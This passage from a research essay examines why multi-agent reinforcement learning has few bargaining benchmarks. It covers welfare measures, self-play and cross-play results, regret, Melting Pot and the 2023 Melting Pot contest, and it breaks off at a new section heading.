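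The 90 per cent agreement reflects the choice of games more than the welfare functions themselves. In a symmetric concert game, the two concerts tie on every measure, so a model succeeds if its two choices match on either concert. Cobben and colleagues left out asymmetric games because these mix the strategic problem with differences between the players' roles, such as power or information. That is sensible for studying whether models cooperate, but in bargaining the players are often arguing about those differences. Cobben and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric versions of the dilemmas. This is plausible for an arms race but doubtful for the concert game, where asymmetry makes the welfare functions disagree.

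### Social dilemmas need several measures too

Researchers who study social dilemmas also need more than one measure. In 2017 Perolat and colleagues proposed four for agents harvesting a shared resource. Efficiency is the total reward (not Pareto efficiency). Equality is how evenly the agents share that reward. Sustainability is the average time at which they collect it. If a group strips an orchard at a steady pace in the first 50 steps of a 250-step game, the average is about 25, and if it picks steadily to the end, the average is about 125. Peace is how rarely agents put each other out of action with a tagging beam. A few agents could keep the orchard healthy by tagging everybody else, which might give a high total reward with little equality or peace.

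The four measures are still in use. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports all of them in an appendix for a twelve-agent harvesting game. The paper defines cooperation as the sum of rewards, but its main results use a different measure for each game. These are the number of rounds in which both agents cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of coins that agents collect in their own colour in the Coin Game, and sustainability in the harvesting game.

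They do this because their experiments change the size of the rewards during training. In one condition the rewards shrink to about 2 per cent of their original size over 4,000 rounds of training, so the sum would fall by about 98 per cent even if the agents behaved as before. The problem of units therefore arises in social dilemmas too. Tripling Column's payoffs in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar effect. The sum is then highest when Column exploits Row, at 15, compared with 12 when both players cooperate. Willis and colleagues can rely on the sum because their definition excludes such games.

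Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, judged agents by both collective reward and equity in a harvesting game and in Clean Up. In Clean Up, a group can earn a high total reward while the same agent does all the river cleaning. Once the group agrees that the river needs cleaning, deciding who does it is a bargaining problem.

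The lack of a single measure can't by itself explain the shortage of bargaining environments. Researchers built commons benchmarks anyway, and either reported several numbers or picked one and put the rest in an appendix. Melting Pot and the automated negotiation competitions rank agents by the rewards they earn, so their main scores don't need a welfare function. The explanation is still partly right, because the total payoff is a less adequate measure for bargaining. In a commons, it usually separates ruin from success well enough for a first paper, but in an asymmetric bargain it also favors one successful agreement over another.

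### Scoring failure without choosing a fair split

A researcher who can't say which deal is best can still recognise a failure. If Row and Column go to different concerts, both get nothing, which is the worst result by the sum, the minimum or the product of their payoffs. Both would have preferred to attend either concert together, which is clear without a theory of fairness.

The easiest measure is the **agreement rate**, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. It counts all deals equally, even when some are worse for both sides. In the job negotiation described earlier, it would count a low salary and a September start (worth 0.3 and 0.2) as a success, although a high salary and a May start (0.7 and 0.8) would have been better for both agents.

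The **distance to the Pareto frontier** (the set of efficient outcomes) captures this. The bad deal's straight-line distance from the nearest efficient deal is 0.72, and the good deal's is zero. Like sums, distances change with the units, but the share of negotiations that end below the frontier doesn't, because changing the scale doesn't change which deals each side prefers. To use either measure, an experimenter has to know what every possible deal is worth to both sides. Singh and colleagues point out that real negotiation data lack this information, but the designer of a simulated negotiation has it from the start.

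The **share of surplus lost** accounts for the size of each failure. In the earlier car sale, the seller's high asking price gives an agreement rate of only 50 per cent, but the two sides lose only a seventh of the available surplus, because each lost sale would have been worth 500 to them together and each completed one is worth 3,000. Neither measure should be expected to reach a perfect score here, since private information makes some failures unavoidable.

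The surplus measure is neutral between ways of dividing money, because every division has the same total. In the asymmetric concert game, it reintroduces the utilitarian preference for the larger total, so going to Stravinsky together would count as losing a fifth of the surplus (4 instead of 5), even though Column would be worse off at Bach.

Mutual aggression in Chicken is a failure by any of these measures, because it is the worst outcome for both sides. In one version of the game, Cobben and colleagues told each side that the other had signed a binding contract to yield. Models often responded aggressively, and the share of games in which both sides were aggressive rose from 6 to 38 per cent.

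Stastny and colleagues wanted a score that also gave credit for reaching any reasonable deal. For each welfare function w in a chosen set, their **normalised score** calculates

(w at the outcome − w at disagreement) ÷ (w at the best possible outcome − w at disagreement)

and then keeps the highest result. A score of 1 means that the outcome is the best possible according to at least one welfare function in the set, and a score of 0 means that the agents did no better than disagreement. This let them compare games with different payoffs and test agents with partners trained on other welfare functions. They also had to specify what disagreement means in each game. In their bargaining version of the Coin Game, for example, it means that the agents stand still and block each other from collecting any coins, which gives both of them zero.

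The weakness of the score is that it depends on the set. The table applies three possible sets to the asymmetric concert game.

| Outcome | Sum only | Sum and minimum | Sum, minimum and Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stravinsky together | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Different concerts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a welfare function can raise a score but never lower it, so a broad enough set would give full marks to almost any efficient deal. Stastny and colleagues used the welfare functions from their own experiments, which for one training method were the sum and the sum with a penalty for inequality. That is reasonable in an experiment with a few known agents. In a public benchmark, a team whose agents aimed for the Nash product could complain that they had lost a tenth of their score by choosing the fair coin, and the organisers would have to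 decide whether to add the Nash product to the set.

All of these measures also score a pair of agents together, so an agent that always concedes would do well on agreement rate and the normalised score, even if its partner took nearly all the gains.

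## The view that many equilibria make agents hard to rank

Even with an agreed measure of good outcomes, a benchmark has to score individual agents, and in a bargaining problem an agent's result depends heavily on which agent it plays. Suppose one developer submits an agent that always goes to Bach in the asymmetric concert game (4 for Row and 1 for Column at Bach, 2 each at Stravinsky), and another submits one that always goes to Stravinsky. Both always coordinate in self-play, but they get nothing when they play each other.

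Which agent does better in a tournament depends on p, the share of partners who pick Bach. In Row's seat, always picking Bach earns 4p on average and always picking Stravinsky earns 2(1 − p), so Bach is better when p is above 1/3. In Column's seat, the same strategies earn p and 2(1 − p), so Bach is better only when p is above 2/3. If each agent plays both seats equally often, they earn 2.5p and 2(1 − p), and Bach is better when p is above 4/9.

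The table applies this to a tournament with nine partners.

| Partners who pick Bach | Average for always Bach | Average for always Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 0.83 | **1.33** |
| 4 of 9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 of 9 | **1.39** | 0.89 |

From a tie at four, changing one partner's habit in either direction decides the winner, even though the two agents being compared stay the same. The result therefore depends largely on which nine partners are chosen.

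Many equilibria alone do not make agents hard to rank. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also has many, but nearly all agent designers aim for equal cooperation, so an agent that cooperates with its own copies will usually cooperate with other people's agents too. A self-play score, which takes no extra work to collect, is then a fair guide to how the agent will do with others, whereas in a bargaining problem it can be badly misleading.

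### Self-play and cross-play in the 2021 experiments

Stastny and colleagues tested this difference directly. They trained agents in two social dilemmas, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, and in two bargaining problems, the repeated asymmetric concert game and their bargaining version of the Coin Game. In the ordinary Coin Game, an agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up and loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. The pair does best if each agent takes only coins of its own colour, but each can earn more by taking every coin. The bargaining Coin Game is also a social dilemma, but the repeated concert game is not, because neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other.

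They used two training methods, both known to produce cooperation in social dilemmas. **Learning with opponent-learning awareness** (LOLA) changes how an agent improves its policy. An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed and moves in whatever direction raises its own reward. A LOLA learner also allows for the fact that its partner is learning, and updates its parameters θ₁ by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

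where V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected rewards, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the directions of steepest increase in each agent's parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. The middle term is ordinary learning. The last term measures how the agent's own change would alter the partner's next learning step, and how much that step would help or hurt the agent. LOLA agents can therefore learn to retaliate in ways that teach a partner to cooperate. Nobody gives them a welfare function.

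The other method, a generalised tit-for-tat, does take a welfare function as an input. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises that function and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. During play it estimates how much the partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and switches to punishment when it detects a defection. Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents to maximise the sum of the two players' rewards, and others to maximise that sum minus a penalty for inequality between the players' recent rewards.

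In the two social dilemmas, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated with each other. In the bargaining problems they did slightly worse when both had trained on the same welfare function and much worse when they had trained on different ones. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives average payoffs for the repeated concert game over 40 training runs.

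| Pairing | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximising the sum, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximising the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both averse to inequality, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both averse to inequality, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each kind | 0.00 | 0.00 |

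Pairs of LOLA agents trained in the same run learned to always go to Bach, always go to Stravinsky, or take turns. Nearly every pair came close to an efficient outcome, so the method looks successful in self-play. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, the total payoff fell from about 4 to 2. On average, these agents did no better than if they had ignored their partners and picked a concert at random with the right odds, which guarantees 1.33 as Row or 0.67 as Column.

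The tit-for-tat agents' scores would depend heavily on their partners. A benchmark that paired each agent with others trained on the same welfare function would give them nearly full marks. One that paired agents trained on different welfare functions would give the same agents zero.

In the bargaining Coin Game, a pair's score can depend on which agent takes which seat. With the sum-maximising agent in the first seat and the inequality-averse agent in the second, the pair had a normalised score of 0.12, where 1 is the best possible. With the seats reversed they scored 0.92, so the average of 0.52 is far from both results. The likely reason for the difference is that a sum-maximising agent punishes its partner for taking "disagreement" coins, and an inequality-averse agent takes them only in the seat that gains less from the shared coins.

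Some of the researchers' choices made the clash cleaner than it would be in a public competition. They discarded concert-game runs in which an agent trained to maximise the total payoff learned the equal outcome instead, and they picked training settings by how well agents did in self-play. These choices are sensible in an experiment about clashing norms, but a benchmark organiser can't exclude entries for having the wrong norm. The LOLA agents in the bargaining Coin Game were also nearly all alike. Most had an egalitarian outcome, and the researchers labelled the ones slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian", so pairing agents with different labels caused little extra failure. The evidence of a serious clash in that game comes from the tit-for-tat agents.

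The tit-for-tat method also requires that agents have no private information. An agent that did not know its partner's rewards could not work out what the partner had gained by departing from the agreed policy. It would also struggle to tell a partner with a different idea of fairness from one pretending to have it, so hidden rewards would make the agents even harder to rank.

### Agents that can change their norms

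If fixed norms cause the failures, an obvious remedy is to build agents that can follow more than one norm, which Stastny and colleagues call **norm-adaptive**. Their version of tit-for-tat has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts by following one. If the partner seems to follow a different one, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour that looks like plain defection. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets did not overlap.

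The next table gives the normalised scores for the bargaining Coin Game. "Either" means an agent that accepts both welfare functions.

| First seat | Second seat: sum | Second seat: inequality-averse | Second seat: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making one agent flexible raised the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a sum-maximising agent in the first seat did worse with a flexible partner (0.69) than with another sum-maximiser (0.82), perhaps because the flexible partner sometimes began with the other norm.

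The more serious problem is that other agents can exploit flexibility. The 2021 draft contains a simple version for the concert game, in which each agent announces the welfare functions it will accept and the pair follows one chosen at random from those on both lists. If the lists don't overlap, each agent follows its own favourite. The table shows what happens when Row's favourite is the sum, which leads to Bach, and Column's is equality, which leads to Stravinsky.

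| | Column insists on equality | Column accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists on the sum** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both are flexible, they get the compromise a fair coin would give them. But Row can then raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the sum, and Column can raise its own from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, they get nothing. This turns the concert game into a game of Chicken over who will be flexible.

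A ranking of these agents would depend on the population, as the original ranking did. If some partners are flexible and the rest insist on the opposite norm, a flexible Row agent earns 3 with a flexible partner and 2 with a stubborn one, while an insistent Row agent earns 4 and 0. Insisting earns more on average when over two-thirds of the partners are flexible, and the same threshold holds for Column. A benchmark full of accommodating partners would therefore rank stubborn agents highest, and if developers copied them, the next edition would be full of agents that fail against each other.

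Stastny and colleagues contrast this with a pure coordination game, in which the two players only have to make the same choice and don't care which. Accepting either option in that game is never worse than insisting on one, whatever the partner does, so a benchmark can always reward flexibility. Agents are hard to rank because players' interests conflict over the equilibria, and many equilibria without that conflict are much easier to deal with.

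More careful design can reduce this tradeoff but not remove it. Suppose Row's policy belongs to an equilibrium in which the pair goes to Bach, and Column's belongs to one in which they go to Stravinsky. Row cannot get more than 2 against Column's policy, since otherwise Row would have had a reason to abandon the Stravinsky equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Column cannot get more than 1. At best, such a pair could meet at each concert a third of the time and miss each other the rest of the time, which pays exactly 2 and 1. For the pair to do better, at least one agent has to be willing to give way to the other, and a partner could then exploit that willingness.

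The worst case is much lower than that ceiling. In an appendix, Stastny and colleagues prove that under certain conditions two agents can each be optimal by their own welfare function and still punish each other forever. In the concert game, Row punishes Column most harshly by always going to Bach, and Column punishes Row most harshly by always going to Stravinsky. To an observer, permanent mutual punishment would look exactly like two people each stubbornly attending their favourite concert.

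### Testing agents with partners they have never met

The usual answer to unreliable self-play scores is to test agents with held-out partners, which the developers never had access to in training. Melting Pot uses background players for this, and *marl-jax* reports more than 256 test scenarios in Melting Pot's second version, so the approach works at scale.

Leibo and colleagues describe three kinds of test. In visitor mode, a few of the agents under test join a larger group of unfamiliar agents. In resident mode, the agents under test are the larger group, and a few unfamiliar agents join them. In a universalization test, every player is a copy of the same agent, which exposes policies that only work if others behave differently. The designers also trained an "exploiter" directly on each test scenario so that they could scale scores roughly from random play to a specialist's performance.

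When every laboratory tests its agents with the same unfamiliar partners, an agent can't do well by relying on a convention that it shares only with its training partners. The results show why self-play scores are not enough. In Bach or Stravinsky, two of the training methods did about as well in self-play when the agents shared their rewards as when each agent kept its own. But with unfamiliar partners, the agents that had shared rewards scored much closer to random play.

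Testing with held-out partners still requires choosing who the partners are. The 2021 version of Bach or Stravinsky had one scenario in which everyone else was a Bach fan and another in which everyone else was a Stravinsky fan. Counting them equally sets p to 1/2. Melting Pot uses the symmetric payoffs, so with equal time in both seats, an agent that always picks Bach ties with one that always picks Stravinsky. With the asymmetric payoffs, the same two scenarios would put the Bach agent ahead, by 1.25 to 1. Adding a second scenario with Stravinsky fans would reverse the order.

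The scenarios can also have an answer to the bargaining question built in. In one test in Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting world, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve that are planting green. Leibo and colleagues write that the newcomers need to give up on red and help with green. In the other, a single visitor keeps planting green among agents that prefer red, and the residents are supposed to zap it with a beam. Both tests reward going along with the majority. This is a reasonable norm, and an agent that learns it will avoid many pointless conflicts, but it is little help when the two sides are the same size.

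Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that ranking agents by skill is complicated and that the result depends on how much each scenario contributes to the overall score. They still ranked the agents, using a simple method they called "far from the only option".

### Measuring regret

Another approach is to measure **regret**, which is how much more a player could have earned by switching to its best reply while everyone else kept their strategies. Regret is zero for every player at an equilibrium and positive for at least one player otherwise, so researchers can use it to judge a set of strategies without choosing a population of unfamiliar players.

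Researchers already use regret to evaluate agents in bargaining games. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) tests a method for finding equilibria from a fixed set of recorded games. In its test case, two players negotiate over how to divide a pool of items, each with private values for them. They alternate offers for up to ten turns, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The method tended to find strategies with lower regret than the alternatives did. Regret therefore gave the paper a clear number to report for a bargaining problem in which players have private information and lose out by failing to agree.

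But low regret means only that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. The table gives the regret at four outcomes of the asymmetric concert game.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Row's regret | Column's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach together | 4, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stravinsky together | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose at random with equilibrium odds | 1.33, 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Row at Bach, Column at Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

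Regret correctly scores the last outcome as a failure. But it gives a perfect score to the third, in which Row goes to Bach two-thirds of the time, Column goes one-third of the time, and they miss each other on most evenings. Both players would be better off attending either concert together, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

The same thing can happen in the item negotiation. Suppose each player demands everything on every turn and never accepts an offer. Neither can gain by changing strategy, because the other will refuse any proposal and the only offer available to accept is worth nothing. Both players then have zero regret and zero payoff, so a complete breakdown can count as a perfect solution when judged by regret.

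Ranking agents by regret can even favour the less fair result. When both concert-goers said they would accept either norm, they reached a compromise worth 3 to Row and 1.5 to Column, but Row's regret was 1 and Column's was 0.5 because each could have done better by insisting. When Row insisted and Column gave way, neither had any regret. Selecting agents for low regret would therefore tend to eliminate the pair that accepted either norm.

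Nguyen and Wellman describe their task as selecting among candidate equilibria, and they judge each candidate by how confident they can be that it has low regret. That criterion suits a solver working from limited data, but a benchmark for bargaining failure should also measure how much of the surplus the players left behind and whether strategies from one solution work with those from another. Regret is measured for a combination of strategies, not a single agent, so two agents from separate zero-regret solutions can still fail to coordinate, as when they go to different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky.

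### Leaderboards that exist anyway

Automated negotiation competitions rank negotiators despite this difficulty. They use the entrants as each other's partners, so a strategy that wins one year may do badly against different entrants. The argument from many equilibria therefore works better as an explanation of why MARL researchers found bargaining less convenient than a commons, where self-play could give them a quick and usually reliable score. This is still an inference, since nobody appears to have documented a researcher abandoning a bargaining benchmark for this reason.

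Organisers may discard information about payoffs in order to rank agents. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a recent leaderboard paper, rates 39 language models on ten games, including more than 28,000 rounds of a negotiation over books, hats and basketballs with hidden values. To combine the negotiation with chess and poker, the paper reduces every game to a win, a draw or a loss for each model, then fits a strength γ to each model so that model i beats model j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). If the winner of a negotiation is the side with the higher payoff, a deal worth 6 to one side and 8 to the other counts as a loss for the first, while a breakdown that leaves both with nothing counts as a draw, so a model trying to maximise its rating would have a reason to walk away from the deal.

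Plomecka and colleagues note that their ratings depend on the pool of models and on the assumption that a single strength score can summarise each model. That assumption is fairly harmless in chess, but in the concert game, an agent that always picks Bach would look strong or weak depending on how many of the other agents had learned to pick Stravinsky.

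## The view that the field inherited its benchmarks from DeepMind

Problems with scoring and ranking matter more because researchers often reuse existing environments instead of designing a new one for each paper. In mixed-motive MARL, many of these environments came from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. On this view, researchers study the commons because environments for it already existed, with code, published scores and a literature to cite. The history is well documented, but its effect on what researchers chose to study is mostly inferred.

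### From an apple orchard to a shared test suite

In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In one of its two games, players gather apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. The paper's more reusable contribution was a method for showing that a simulated world is a social dilemma. Leibo's group trained many agents, sorted their policies into cooperative and defecting ones, and played these against each other. They put the average rewards in a two-by-two payoff table and could then check it for a temptation to defect. Willis and colleagues' 2025 definition of a social dilemma still relies on separate sets of cooperating and defecting policies.

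Later in 2017 Julien Perolat and colleagues, also at DeepMind, published the harvesting game that Commons Harvest is based on, along with the four measures described earlier. In 2018 DeepMind's Edward Hughes and colleagues added Clean Up. They used it and a harvesting game to test agents that lose reward when others earn more or less than they do, which gave later researchers two games and a baseline method to improve on.

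Melting Pot (2021) combined these games with many others in one suite and tested agents with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues wanted it to do for MARL what ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had done for image recognition. They argued that a shared test allows like-for-like comparison and channels competition between research groups. The 2022 version added more games, scores for several training methods, and full support for games in which players have different roles. Leibo co-wrote all five papers and helped organise the 2023 contest that used the suite.

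The 2021 version of Melting Pot left out features that matter for bargaining. Leibo and colleagues name communication as the largest category of existing research that they did not represent. They also omitted turn-based games, and in most formal bargaining games the players take turns making offers. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the first version fully supported only symmetric games, which don't suit a buyer and a seller with different roles. Anyone could have added the missing parts, since DeepMind had released the code and its researchers invited extensions. But a researcher who wanted two agents to exchange offers would have found little in Melting Pot to start from.

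### How an environment passes from one paper to the next

Suppose a doctoral student has a new training method that should help selfish agents cooperate. If she tests it in Clean Up, she can download the game, look up how existing methods score, and spend her time on her own. If she invents a bargaining game, she has to program it, run the older methods on it, and tune them well enough that reviewers trust the comparison. A reviewer may still ask why she left out Clean Up, so she needs both games. If she runs short of time, the bargaining game is the one she can drop.

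Free code lets researchers adapt existing games instead of building new ones. Willis and colleagues shrank each square of the Melting Pot map from 64 pixels to one. They also rescaled the growth of apples and pollution in Clean Up so that fewer than seven agents could play without changing the incentives. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants, other researchers have rebuilt Melting Pot scenarios in a version that needs less computing.

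Published baselines save even more work. Agapiou and colleagues trained each baseline agent for a billion steps and ran the training three times in every environment. Those scores can also determine which games researchers pick. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) chose four of the 37 Melting Pot environments that are not zero-sum. It took the three where the scores of previously tested models varied least and the one where they varied most. Two of the four were versions of Commons Harvest.

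Reviewers' expectations are harder to document. Willis and colleagues call Commons Harvest and Clean Up "standard benchmarks" for social dilemmas and cite five papers from 2019 to 2023 as examples. Authors who skip a standard benchmark probably have to explain why, though this is a guess about reviewers. One of the five papers, by Kyrill Schmid and colleagues, proposed a market in which agents trade shares in each other's rewards. Schmid was also the first author of the 2020 paper that introduced two bargaining environments, divide-the-grid and the seller-and-buyer game, but turned to the familiar dilemmas for this later method.

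Machine learning as a whole shows the same tendency. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch and colleagues, examined dataset use from 2015 to 2020. It found that research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that use across the field was concentrated on datasets from a small number of elite institutions. The study was about datasets, not simulated worlds or MARL, so it makes the DeepMind explanation more plausible without confirming it.

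### The 2023 contest

The contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, is a good test of this explanation because some of its organisers cared about bargaining. One of the nine was Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the 2021 complaint about missing bargaining environments and later the 2023 one. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's event page, *Cooperative AI Contest*, four of the others worked at Google DeepMind, which also sponsored the contest.

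The Cooperative AI Foundation advertised the contest as covering "iterated social dilemmas and mixed-motive coordination games", but its list of grants says the scenarios tested "coordination, bargaining and enforcement/commitment". It lists 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the report on the results, gives over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, which may be the same count under a different label. Of these teams, 73 submitted agents in the first phase and 23 reached the final, where the organisers tested them in 51 scenarios that no one else had seen.

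Trivedi and colleagues mention bargaining problems in their introduction, citing Schelling's essay. They chose four environments and listed behaviours that each might bring out.

| Environment | Players | Behaviours listed |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 | Reciprocity, deception, teaching, sanctioning, coalition formation |
| Clean Up | 7 | Reciprocity, resource sharing, convention following, sanctioning, coalition formation |
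| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Stubbornness, **bargaining**, coalition formation, convention following |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Resource sharing, reciprocity, territoriality, resisting temptation |

Bargaining appears once on the list, for the berry-planting game. The list also includes sanctioning, which is a form of enforcement, so the foundation's statement has some basis there too. Commitment is not on the list. The main text reports no separate result for bargaining or commitment. An organiser could not tell from the ranking whether a team's agents had failed to agree on a berry colour or had been slow at planting.

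The rules made such failures harder to notice. The organisers defined social welfare as the sum of all players' rewards, saying in a footnote that this was for simplicity and to avoid taking a stance on how to combine preferences. They limited the contest to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its own goals while promoting that sum. But they ranked teams by the average reward of each team's own agents, on a scale where 1 matched the best published Melting Pot baseline. Eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1.

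The winner submitted no learning agents. It wrote separate rules for each environment, including a way to tell its own agents from the organisers' agents and a routine for avoiding enemy beams. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the other players badly off, especially when those teams used fixed rules. In one recording, two agents from the same team eliminate the only outsider, who had a competing claim to the territory, then agree to divide it between themselves and collect a high reward.

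The overall ranking was a poor guide to performance in the bargaining game. Statistical profiles of eight teams, estimated from their scores and from labels describing each scenario, show that the best of the eight at Allelopathic Harvest was a low-ranked team that did badly almost everywhere else. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later applied the same kind of analysis to cooperative abilities and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no such abilities. They suggest that some teams may have aimed at those scenarios, though the teams' intentions cannot be inferred from the scores alone.

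The contest also shows how the field inherited its benchmarks, since the organisers supplied a starter kit with a working baseline and most submissions built on it. Trivedi and colleagues justify using Melting Pot by noting that earlier contests had covered bargaining and negotiation (for the latter they cite the automated negotiation competition), while learning agents still lacked a general test of cooperation. That division was reasonable, but it left bargaining to another field's benchmark. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up contest that moved to language models and to Concordia, another DeepMind tool.

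### What later researchers took from the suite

Researchers continue to build on Melting Pot. In a notice for a May 2026 seminar, NataliaFA of the Cooperative AI Foundation introduces Molten Pot, a benchmark presented by Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town. It uses five Melting Pot environments to test agents that learn only from recordings of other agents' play, about a terabyte in total. The notice reports a significant "social robustness gap" when the agents face increasingly complex social situations.

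The environments people pick are more telling evidence. The table sorts the environments that four projects chose, using the earlier classification of Melting Pot by main difficulty.

| Project | Social dilemma | Coordination | Conflict over which efficient outcome to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 contest | Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up | | Allelopathic Harvest, Territory |
| *CoDreamer* (2024) | | Daycare, Coop Mining, Collaborative Cooking (2) | |
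| Theory of Mind workshop paper (2025) | Commons Harvest (2) | Chemistry | Territory |
| Willis and colleagues (2025) | Commons Harvest, Clean Up, Externality Mushrooms | | |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **3** |

Social dilemmas make up seven of the fifteen environments the four projects chose, but only ten of the 49 in the suite. None of the projects chose Bach or Stravinsky, Chicken or Fruit Market. The sample is small, and one project set out to study social dilemmas, so the proportions could easily change with a wider search. But inheritance alone can't explain why the projects passed over Bach or Stravinsky, because anyone who inherited Clean Up also inherited that game, with the same free code, published scores and unfamiliar partners.

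Reuse can also remove the conflict from a game. *CoDreamer* (2024), a method for agents that learn to communicate, replaced each player's reward with the sum of everyone's rewards. It also left out the tests with unfamiliar partners, because the focus was cooperative performance and not how agents adapt to strangers. Both choices suited that focus, but summing the rewards would turn Bach or Stravinsky into a coordination game, since neither player would care any longer which concert they attended together.

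### DeepMind's own bargaining games

DeepMind researchers studied negotiation as well as social dilemmas. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), by Kris Cao and colleagues, including Leibo, has two agents divide a set of items when neither knows how much the other values them. DeepMind's Yoram Bachrach and colleagues later trained agents to negotiate over forming teams. Tešić and colleagues cite the finding that these agents' rewards correlated highly with the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a group's earnings according to what each member contributes to the possible teams.

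DeepMind also studied commitment. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and can promise to support each other's moves. In 2022 János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind let AI players agree on joint plans, then introduced players that broke their agreements and studied how others could punish them. This work is much closer to the commitment problem than anything in the contest.

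OpenSpiel, a library of games that DeepMind released in 2019, includes bargaining games among many others. Leibo and colleagues listed turn-based games as an omission from Melting Pot and cited OpenSpiel as the example. DeepMind therefore had Melting Pot for simulated worlds with many players and OpenSpiel for turn-based games, and bargaining fitted more naturally into OpenSpiel. Someone looking for a test of cooperation would tend to find Melting Pot.

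The best-known game of this kind did not start at DeepMind. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues, mostly at Facebook, popularised it in *Deal or No Deal?*, in which two negotiators with hidden values divide books, hats and balls. If one negotiator values only the books and the other only the hats, both can get everything they want, but only if they find out what the other side values. At least three 2026 papers use this game or a close relative of it:

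| Paper | Version of the game | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Wellman | Agents make offers for up to ten turns, using OpenSpiel | Regret |
| Plomecka and colleagues | Language models make offers and chat | Win, draw or loss |
| Singh and colleagues | Records of human negotiations | Closeness to the Nash solution |

The item-splitting game has therefore lasted about as long as the harvesting game, and DeepMind helped preserve both, since Plomecka and colleagues work there and at the data science platform Kaggle. Bargaining environments, then, also spread once someone has packaged them. But the game came without a scoring rule, so results from the three papers cannot be compared directly. By the earlier definitions, it is a widely used testbed that never became a single benchmark, whereas Melting Pot comes with a score.

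### Whether one laboratory chose the problems or kept them alive

Social dilemmas were studied long before DeepMind existed, though the field might look different today if DeepMind had started with bargaining in 2017. Willis and colleagues trace the classical models to work by Schelling in 1973 and Robert Axelrod in 1980. Agapiou and colleagues write that research in institutional economics on natural resources and public goods inspired some of their scenarios. In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich at Facebook introduced the Coin Game, a social dilemma that Stastny and colleagues later adapted for bargaining. Facebook and its rival DeepMind turned to social dilemmas and to negotiation within about a year of each other, which suggests that neither choice was peculiar to DeepMind.

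DeepMind's influence explains why particular games lasted much better than it explains why bargaining games are scarce. Without its code and scores, later researchers would probably have used a wider range of commons games, and fewer papers would have reused the same river and orchard games. It is less clear that they would have used more bargaining games. The contest organisers wanted environments that call for cooperation to reach "a socially optimal solution", but an asymmetric bargaining problem has no outcome that everyone accepts as optimal. A preference for problems with such a solution could have led researchers to the commons whichever laboratory had published first.

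An inherited environment also limits what researchers can study. They can use the item-splitting game to ask why negotiators with hidden values walk away from good deals. But like the automated negotiation competitions, the game has no way for two agents to lock themselves into incompatible demands, so researchers who want to study that have to build it themselves.

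## The view that hidden information and commitment cost too much to build

The fourth explanation for the shortage is that hidden information and binding commitments, which the inherited games lack, take too much work to add. A commons needs a map, a rule for how fast apples grow back and a count of the apples each agent eats. The missing bargaining environments need more code and some mathematics. Nobody appears to have published how much time or money such an environment takes to build, so the best evidence is the work recent builders had to do.

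### What hidden values add to a game

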